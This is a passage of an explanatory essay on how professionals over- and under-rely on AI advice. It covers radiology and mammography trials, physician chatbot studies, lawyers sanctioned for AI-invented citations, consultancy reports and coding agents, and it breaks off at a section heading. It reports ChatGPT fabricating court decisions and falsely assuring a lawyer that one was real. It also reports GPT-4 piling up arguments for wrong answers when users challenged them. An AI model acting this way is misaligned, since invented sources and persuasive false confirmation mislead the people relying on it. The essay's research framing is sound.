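The form of the advice also matters. Radiologists have to accept or reject a suggested category, but they can move their own estimate partway towards a probability. Dratsch proposed showing how confident the system is to guard against automation bias. The chest X-ray experiment suggests that this isn't enough, because radiologists saw a probability for every condition and still became less accurate when the AI was uncertain.

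A radiologist may classify an image correctly and still follow a wrong AI estimate when deciding how to manage the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees in breast imaging saw wrong risk estimates from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. These changes would not show up in an experiment that recorded only the category.

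### Two years of flagged blood clots

The patients in both experiments had finished treatment long before, so mistakes could not harm anyone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied real diagnoses at a large US hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. The AI moved suspicious scans to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert with a heatmap.

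Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell whether the radiologists had learned that the flags were usually right or had stopped checking them so carefully. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others accepted almost all of them, with no clear link to experience.

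The agreement rates alone don't show whether radiologists trust the AI too much or too little, because that also depends on how often its flags are right. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 scans show a clot and the AI finds 88 of them. If it also flags 14% of the healthy scans, it raises 126 false alarms and only 41% of its flags are right, so accepting 84% of them would be far too many. If it flags only 2% of the healthy scans, 83% of its flags are right, so accepting 84% is about the right number, though radiologists might still accept some wrong flags and reject some right ones.

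Patient deaths stayed roughly the same after the AI was introduced, even though each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans per month. That makes a large, harmful rise in over-reliance less likely. But most patients had no clot, and death rates would probably not reveal a modest number of wrong diagnoses.

### The Swedish screening trial

A randomised trial gives better evidence of what AI does for patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the breast screening trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with AI or to the usual system, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

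In the screening trial described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see every score. For scores of 8 and above, they first looked at the images unaided and then saw marks on the suspicious areas. They were told to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk for further tests, unless the AI had made an obvious mistake.

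*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

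| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found more of the cancers without raising more false alarms. The main question was whether interval cancers would increase. They were 12% less common with AI, but the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as the limit, but it doesn't establish a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reproduces a press release that nevertheless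 presents the 12% as a reduction due to AI.

Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, yet that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should show how much the earlier diagnoses helped patients.

The trial supports using an AI score to decide where radiologists spend their time, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend. But it didn't test their proposal to let the AI decide some cases alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The radiologists also saw the AI's score, which Agarwal and colleagues would usually hide from the person deciding.

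The trial provides much less evidence about reliance. Screening in the AI group differed in several ways at once, including the allocation of readers, the visible scores, the marks and the rule on recalls, and the totals don't show which of these led to the extra cancers being found. Radiologists may have relied too much on low scores and missed cancers that a second reader would have caught, while the marks on high-scoring mammograms helped them find enough others to make up for it. The recall rule also makes reliance harder to judge. It covered about 530 women, equal to nearly half of all recalls in the AI group, and a radiologist who recalled one of them may have been following the rule rather than trusting the AI.

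The readers were also more experienced than the group that did worst with planted errors. Of the 16 radiologists in the trial, 14 had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read a mammogram alone. A clinic that gave the same system to trainees might not get the same results.

England is starting a larger trial at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Such a trial could measure reliance by recording radiologists' first answers, as the judge-advisor experiments do with their participants. The Swedish radiologists already looked at high-scoring mammograms before seeing the AI's marks, so recording their verdicts at that point would add little work.

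## Physicians diagnosing with a chatbot

A radiologist's software has already analyzed the image and displays its result, whereas a physician using a chatbot has to decide whether to consult it, what to tell it and which parts of a long reply to use. She can therefore miss good advice without rejecting it, for example by leaving out a symptom that would have led the chatbot to the right diagnosis.

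### GPT-4 and fifty physicians

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 experiment in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal references, and a random half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4, a leading model at the time. The full cases had never been made public, so GPT-4 couldn't have memorised the answers.

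For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as a blood test. Graders who didn't know which physicians had used the chatbot gave one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to two for each set of findings for or against it, and up to two for the final diagnosis. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 19 points per case, which would leave up to two for the next steps.

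Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was two points, with an uncertainty range from four points worse to eight points better with GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the cases directly, its median score was 92%.

The trial doesn't show that the physicians rejected good advice, although the result looks like under-reliance because they had a tool that could score 92% and did hardly better than physicians without it. The researchers got that score with a prompt they had refined over several attempts. The physicians wrote their own prompts without training and may never have seen an answer that good. The researchers also didn't record what the physicians thought before they consulted GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, points out that the trial didn't identify overconfidence as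 the cause either.

The scoring may also have favoured the model. If the total is 19, findings for and against the diagnoses account for 12 points and the final diagnosis for only two. A physician who named the right disease but left out the findings against each diagnosis could score at most 68%, and chatbots rarely leave an answer field blank. GPT-4's score came from only 18 answers, three for each case, and its lead over the physicians without it could plausibly have been from two to 30 percentage points.

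### What later trials found

Later trials mostly found that chatbots helped. In another GPT-4 trial, 92 physicians made treatment decisions rather than diagnoses. According to the same review, access to the model raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested an AI that gave either the first or second opinion. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested 60 physicians trained to use AI.

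The newest model in these trials was GPT-5, from 2025. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the three they listed. They also summarise the earlier results:

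| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| 60 AI-trained physicians | 42.6% | 71.4% | – |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The cases and scoring differ between rows, so only figures within a row are comparable. The gain in the kidney trial may look large partly because the group without AI had no other references to use.

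That trial gives better evidence of under-reliance than Goh's, because participants in the AI group answered before they saw GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 answers, the participant was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Participants corrected 85 of these, a relative AI reliance of 0.48. In the other 93, they left out a correct diagnosis they had just seen, although they could list three diagnoses. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found similar correction rates of 35% to 47% among individual physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis.

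The kidney trial's results probably understate how often wrong suggestions mislead people. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but those 69 seem to include answers that GPT-5 agreed with. About a quarter of the AI group's first answers were correct, or about 70 if the group gave half of the trial's 556 answers. GPT-5 was wrong in only some of these cases, so the share of those in which it misled people must have been higher than one in 69. Participants could also list three diagnoses, which let them add GPT-5's suggestion without giving up their own.

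### Errors planted in the advice

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan tested how physicians respond to bad advice from a chatbot. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had 44 participants, all with 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the chatbot.

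The scoring in *Trust or Verify* (2025), from Lahore University of Management Sciences, closely followed Goh's. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%. Adjusting for other differences widened the gap from 11.6 to 14 points. For the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages include three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap came from the other three, where the physicians with flawed advice would have scored about 62% instead of 85%.

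The 23-point gap can't all be attributed to automation bias, because nobody in the trial worked without the chatbot. If physicians would have scored 70% on these cases unaided, correct advice raised their scores by 15 points and flawed advice lowered them by eight, and only the eight-point drop could be automation bias. If they would have scored 55% unaided, even the flawed advice helped them. An unaided score that low is possible, since the AI-trained physicians in the earlier trial scored only 42.6% without a chatbot, though those cases may have been harder. Qazi and colleagues showed that errors in the advice lower scores compared with error-free advice, but not that physicians would have done better without the chatbot.

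A simulation by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, compared doctors' diagnoses with and without an AI's suggestions, using the AI's own mistakes instead of planted ones. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o followed every conversation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestions visible and 38.8% with them hidden. Since doctors often made the same mistake as the AI independently, counting every match as over-reliance would greatly exaggerate the AI's influence. The 17-point difference wasn't statistically significant, so the effect of seeing the suggestions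 on these mistakes is uncertain. The assistant raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was right from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

The planted errors were also far more common than a good model's errors are likely to be. If physicians lost 23 points on each flawed case but only one case in 20 was flawed, their average score would fall by about 1.2 points. However, they might catch fewer errors if errors were rare. The result also depends on how convincing the three planted errors were, and testing more physicians on the same cases wouldn't remove that uncertainty.

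### A warning colour for each case

Qazi and colleagues also designed a trial to test whether warnings help. The registered plan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, calls for 50 physicians and again uses six cases, with errors in three of the recommendations. One group sees only the recommendations, while the other also sees ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each recommendation.

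Three language models rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers average the ratings to choose the colour. The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%. If the stated accuracy is 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% produce a red signal because they average 85%, while ratings of 100%, 95% and 90% produce an orange one because they average 95%.

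The three models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also appears to be the model that gives the advice, so only two of the three opinions come from other models.

The stated accuracy is the same for every case, so only the colour can help physicians decide which recommendations to doubt. But each physician sees either both warnings, the stated accuracy and the colour, or neither. If physicians who saw them scored higher, it would be unclear which had helped.

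A higher score also wouldn't show that physicians had judged the recommendations better. Suppose ten of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the signal turns red for eight of those and for nine correct ones. A physician who rechecks the 17 red cases against the patients' records can catch the eight errors and keep the nine correct recommendations. One who rejects everything red also avoids the eight errors, but she rejects the nine correct recommendations too and is now relying on the signal instead of the chatbot. Both miss the other two errors unless they also check cases that didn't turn red.

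Researchers could tell these physicians apart by showing a red signal on correct advice and a green one on wrong advice. Physicians who followed the colour anyway would be relying on the signal instead of judging the advice themselves. This could still be worthwhile if the signal were accurate enough, but they would be no better at noticing when the signal was wrong.

Such a signal would probably be less accurate in practice than in tests with planted errors. The researchers insert these errors themselves, so GPT-5.1 could rate a flawed recommendation low simply because it would have answered differently. A model may be as confident in its own mistakes as in its correct answers, and other models may share those mistakes. The signal could then stay green, as the position alarm on the Royal Majesty stayed silent.

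### Overrides in Kenyan clinics

In a clinic, a physician has to gather the facts that a written case would summarize for her, and the patient may need treatment immediately. Two studies followed real patients at 16 clinics that Penda Health, a private company, runs around Nairobi. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree.

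In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which a clinician had asked GPT-4o for advice. In 62% of the visits, the clinician changed nothing in response. The reviewers judged 115 pieces of advice potentially harmful, and clinicians fully or partly followed 67 (58%) of these. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians acted on only 22% of beneficial advice. That figure seems to include some cases where the AI offered no useful correction, and excluding them raises it to about 25%.

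This result may mean that clinicians kept to their own plans rather than that they preferred bad advice. A second check of the reviewers' most serious cases found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who never changed her plan would count as following that advice and as ignoring every useful correction. Some clinicians did follow new and harmful suggestions, including one that led to an inappropriate antibiotic prescription. The reviewers found no resulting harm to patients.

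In a later version, the AI checked the notes automatically and showed a red alert when it found a serious problem with the clinician's plan. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without this version. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions justified.

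At least half of the 573 decisions to follow the advice partly were unjustified. The panel found 716 decisions unjustified, and even if these included all 232 overrides and every case of full compliance, 289 would remain. A simple override rate would miss unjustified partial compliance, since it counts someone who takes one suggestion out of four as having accepted the advice. These totals don't show how many of the overrides were mistakes, because the 716 also include decisions to follow the advice.

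The AI improved the diagnoses and treatment plans that clinicians wrote in their notes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, and the difference wasn't significant after adjustment for clinic and clinician. The estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more. Failures were too rare for the trial to detect a small benefit. The trial also doesn't show how patients would have fared if clinicians had followed more of the AI's advice.

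Doctors override older medication alerts much more often, in 46% to 96% of cases according to a review cited by *Learning from Disagreement* (2026). That paper, whose corresponding author works at a company, argues that overrides reveal what clinicians know about their patients, and that developers could use them to train better systems. The Kenyan results are a reason for caution, because a system trained to imitate clinicians' decisions would also learn their mistakes if nobody checked which decisions were right.

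Physicians can also have good reasons to take only part of the advice. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians reviewed AI suggestions for written cases. The physicians were used to rationing tests and referrals, while the AI could list them all without that constraint. They kept their original plan in 22.1% of familiar primary care cases but only 7.5% of specialist ones. In the specialist cases, the advice doubled their adherence to recommended practice from 30.2% to 60.4%. They relied on the AI more where they had more to gain from it, as they should if their reliance is calibrated. However, the study was small and didn't measure whether patients would have been better off.

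## Lawyers and consultants who hand in AI errors as their own work

The physicians in Pakistan who followed a chatbot's planted errors harmed nobody, because they were working on written cases without real patients. When a lawyer files a flawed brief, the client may lose the case and the judge may fine whoever signed it. Court records now contain hundreds of cases in which lawyers weren't careful with what a chatbot gave them, which suggests that being answerable for a result doesn't always make people check it.

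### Six decisions that did not exist

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. His lawyers argued that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and on 1 March 2023 they filed a document citing earlier decisions in support. ChatGPT had invented six of those decisions, and Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers that June (*Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, 2023).

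Steven Schwartz, who wrote the document, had about 30 years' experience in state courts but had never used ChatGPT. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried the chatbot, which he took for a kind of search engine. He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline. Its answer supported this position but cited no cases, so he asked for cases to back it up, with requests such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made some up.

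Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury. The two lawyers then had several chances to find the error:

| Chance to check, 2023 | What would have exposed the error | What the lawyers did |
|---|---|---|
| Before filing on 1 March | Looking up every citation | Schwartz confirmed only two cases, and LoDuca read for style and grammar |
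| 15 March: Avianca's lawyers list seven decisions they can't find | Searching for those seven | LoDuca forwarded the reply unread, and Schwartz assumed the cases were hard to access |
| 11 and 12 April: the judge orders copies | Reading the first page of a fake decision | Schwartz attached excerpts from ChatGPT, and LoDuca signed again |

One excerpt, from a decision called *Varghese*, first described a claim over a man's death, then a claim by a different man whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

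Schwartz looked for the full text of *Varghese* and couldn't find it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, though he gave conflicting accounts of when. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that he could find it in two legal databases. Like the position alarm on the Royal Majesty, this was not an independent check, because the answer came from the same source as the error.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake decision. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that things would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's reply or his April orders. Both men knew by April that a judge was waiting for an answer, but neither checked. Castel found bad faith because LoDuca had signed without inquiring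 and Schwartz had kept quiet about his failed search.

### What the count can and can't show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database mainly of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out most mere allegations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal AI vendor Vaquill. It had reached 2,334 in November, when Robert interviewed Charlotin for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

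The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. Part of it may be because the latest quarters are the least complete, since he adds older cases as he finds them.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In Charlotin's entries dated 23 April to 6 May 2026, courts ordered a fine or other payment in seven of the 15 cases involving lawyers and in none of the 25 involving self-represented people. Most of those 25 people received a warning or lost the argument they had tried to support.

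These counts give no error rate, because nobody knows how many filings either group prepares with AI. They therefore can't show whether lawyers, who have more to lose, check more carefully. If lawyers had made 100,000 AI-assisted filings, 800 cases would mean that courts caught fabrications in 0.8% of them; with ten million filings, it would be 0.008%. The true rate would be higher in either case if opponents and judges missed some fabrications. The number of filings is also changing. According to the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, a March 2026 working paper by Shah and Levy found that people representing themselves in US federal courts have brought more cases since generative AI appeared, and file more documents in each.

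Fabricated references are easier to count in scientific papers than in court filings because researchers can search all the papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that at least 146,932 references from 2025 alone didn't exist. No comparable audit covers court filings. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but his database isn't enough to confirm it.

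Individual cases can still be serious. In *Payne v. State*, a criminal case that the Supreme Court of Georgia decided on 5 May 2026, Charlotin records two invented citations and two misdescribed real cases. He lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. The Supreme Court barred the lawyer responsible from appearing before it for six months, cancelled the trial court's order and sent the case back.

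Penalties for lawyers have also grown far beyond $5,000. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's fees and referred the matter to the Alabama State Bar. Larger penalties may have contributed to the recent fall in cases, but models also improved over the same period, so we can't separate the two effects from the totals.

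### The duty to verify

Lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, anyone who presents a document to the court certifies that they believe, "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the document's legal claims. The rule also covers people without a lawyer, and it still applies when someone defends a document they filed earlier. Some courts have since made the duty more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new rule requiring filers to verify that their legal authorities exist and are cited accurately.

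In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association (ABA) stated that a lawyer who relies on an AI tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification" may breach the duty of competence (quoted in Vaquill). The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. According to LawSites (2024), the ABA allows less checking when a tool is designed for legal work, particularly if the lawyer's past experience gives a reasonable basis for relying on it.

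That allowance resembles calibrated reliance, since it ties the amount of checking to how likely the output is to be right. But experience with a tool is a poor measure of that likelihood. Suppose one in 20 of a tool's citations is fake. A lawyer who checks 20 of them will find no fakes about 36% of the time, and may conclude that the tool is safe. If she then files a brief with ten unchecked citations, there is a 40% chance that at least one is fake. National Law Review adds that developers keep changing these tools, so last week's experience may not apply today.

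Tools designed for lawyers have made such errors too. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. These rates are for answers to test questions, not for filings, and the tools have changed since. But for three decisions from 28 and 29 April 2026, Charlotin lists the tool as CoCounsel or a LexisNexis product, both sold to lawyers. The lawyers had to pay between $1,001 and $2,500.

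### An experiment on 758 consultants

Court decisions can't show how the same lawyers would have done without AI. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to a control group without AI, a group with GPT-4, or a group with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts.

About half of the consultants worked on 18 connected tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as thinking of a new product and writing a press release for it. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work more than 40% better. The consultants who had scored below average on an earlier task gained the most.

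The other consultants got a task that the researchers had designed to mislead GPT-4. They had to advise a company with three clothing brands on which one to invest in, using notes from interviews with managers and a spreadsheet of financial figures. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. Someone who combined the two carefully would find the right brand, but GPT-4 tended to choose a wrong one.

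Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 70% did, and with GPT-4 and training, only 60% did. So at least one in six of the consultants who would have chosen correctly without AI chose wrongly with GPT-4, as did more than one in four of those who also had training. The training may have made people more confident in the tool without making them better at spotting its errors. Skitka's students, by contrast, obeyed fewer wrong instructions after training that addressed the errors themselves.

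These percentages don't measure how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work, because the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, much as the mammogram experiment used planted errors. A current model might well solve the brand problem, so a repeat would need a task that the current model gets wrong. The experiment also didn't vary how accountable participants were for their answers, and no client was going to invest in the brand they chose.

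*Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, but the results date from 2023. The closest later experiment in law is *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), in which Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to work with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal tool that searches for real sources, or without AI. Both tools made the students more productive. Students with o1-preview handed in some invented material, while those with the legal tool handed in about as much invented material as those without AI. This suggests that a better tool can remove many of the errors that people fail to catch, but it doesn't show whether they would catch the rest.

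### Deloitte's refund

The consultancy Deloitte had more people to check its work than Schwartz and LoDuca did, but its 2025 report for the Australian government cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The report was about an IT system used to penalise welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the nonexistent works. Deloitte admitted using generative AI and agreed to refund part of the fee of 440,000 Australian dollars, according to a news report quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The government said the report's recommendations still stood.

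Deloitte's reputation depends on careful work, but its report passed through both the firm and the department before an outside reader found the errors. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*, reported a similar failure at KPMG, another of the largest consultancies.

### Why nobody caught the errors

People may skip checks because checking doesn't seem worth the time. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that double-checking can use up the hours that AI saved. How hard a legal brief is to check depends on the kind of error. Hicks describes a free tool that shows within moments whether a cited case exists. Checking whether a real case supports the argument means reading the case. Finding out whether a later court has overturned it usually requires a paid service, and only a lawyer who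 knows the client can tell whether the argument gives too much away.

The time that checking takes is therefore a poor explanation for fake citations. If looking up ten citations takes ten minutes, it would be worth doing even if it prevented a $5,000 fine only once in 50 briefs, since it would save an average of $100 per brief. Lawyers who skip it probably underestimate the chance of an error, as Schwartz did when he assumed that ChatGPT couldn't make up a case. Time is a better explanation for misdescribed cases, because reading ten decisions can take most of a day.

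Fluent text can also hide errors. Schwartz said the fake decisions looked authentic because they had judges' names, detailed facts and legal analysis. That is a weak excuse for *Varghese*, which stopped making sense to anyone who read it, but it fits the consultants better. On the brand problem, graders rated recommendations written with GPT-4 more highly even when they named the wrong brand, so a manager would have learned little about whether a recommendation was right from how well it read.

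Questioning the chatbot may make professionals more likely to hand in its errors. Randazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, studied consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers by challenging them in the chat. GPT-4 often responded with more arguments and data for its original answer, which made a wrong recommendation look better supported.

Some lawyers miss errors even after someone has pointed to them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer responsible admitted that he had revised the brief with AI without checking its citations, and filed a correction the next day. He had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. He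 chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. He may have left the cases unread because the correction he chose was much quicker than reading them. Fluent writing and ignorance of AI don't explain it, since he knew both the general risk and the particular errors.

The third explanation is that each person assumes someone else has checked. LoDuca said he had trusted the work of a colleague of more than 25 years. In the Georgia case, the judge, who is supposed to be a check on the lawyers, missed the errors, and a higher court cancelled the judge's order because of them. Skitka similarly found that adding a second crew member made no significant difference to errors. Adding a reviewer can even let more errors through. One careful reviewer who catches 80% of errors misses 20%, while two reviewers who each catch only half, because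 each counts on the other, together miss 25%, even if their misses are independent.

This explanation fits the Mata case best, because LoDuca was supposed to check the filing before signing it and he opened none of the cases. For Deloitte it is only a guess, since the public accounts don't show who reviewed the references.

All three explanations would matter less if people expected someone to notice their errors. According to Axios, researchers found in a March 2026 paper that service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Holding people responsible for errors may do little when they think nobody will notice. But the court cases don't show that liability has no effect, because lawyers who checked and removed a fake citation never appear in Charlotin's database. Experiments that vary incentives can measure that effect better.

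### Liability without control

Professionals have a sound reason to keep control of delegated work when they are liable for it. A lawyer who must answer for a brief needs the time and the means to find its errors, whoever drafted it. Liability can also lead to under-reliance. A lawyer who is liable for the AI's mistakes, but whose client pays for extra hours, has reason to work by hand even on tasks the tool does better.

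The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that a human operator can take the blame for an accident even when they had little control over it, and that this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

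One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled the valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators believed the valve was shut and made the accident worse. Many people blamed them, although the designers had given them no direct indication of the valve's position.

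Schwartz and LoDuca don't fit this description, because their liability matched their control over the document. They had the right to change it, could have exposed the fake decisions in minutes, and had more than two months of warnings before the first admission.

Elish's claim applies better when someone else decides how much checking is possible. Suppose a firm gives a junior lawyer eight hours to approve 40 AI-drafted contracts, and each takes 30 minutes to check properly, so she can check only 16. If she approves all 40 and one of the 24 she didn't check contains a serious error, she is responsible because she signed it, but the firm made the error likely by setting that workload. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has formal authority over all 40 contracts but real authority over at most the 16 she can check.

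People can also come to rely on AI without deciding to. A senior Crown prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report from November 2026 saying that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. She could still have looked the case up, and two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. But a search engine that places AI text above its results makes such errors more likely, and the lawyer bears the consequences.

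People who represent themselves have less control over AI work than lawyers do. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Willison, wrote that most people in the United States can't afford a lawyer, so it is no wonder that they depend on free or cheap AI tools. They can look up whether a case exists, but they may not have the training to tell whether it supports them or the subscription to check whether it is still good law. Rule 11 applies to them too. Courts usually warn them instead of fining them, which makes some allowance for these limits, but they may still lose the argument.

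Under Rule 11, a law firm also shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances, so Castel made Schwartz and LoDuca's firm jointly liable for the $5,000. Schwartz had turned to ChatGPT because he lacked access to federal cases, a problem only the firm could fix. By the time Castel ruled, the firm had paid for wider access to its research service and arranged training on AI.

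## Software developers and the decisions they hand to coding agents

Software developers can test much of their work by running it. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit a software project's files and run commands, such as the project's tests. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through a series of steps, often correcting its own errors, before it returns a set of changes.

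Developers can run a program to see whether it works today, but that doesn't show whether the next developer will be able to change it or whether an attacker can break in. Developers therefore still have to decide which choices to leave to the agent and how much of its code to read.

### What experienced developers keep for themselves

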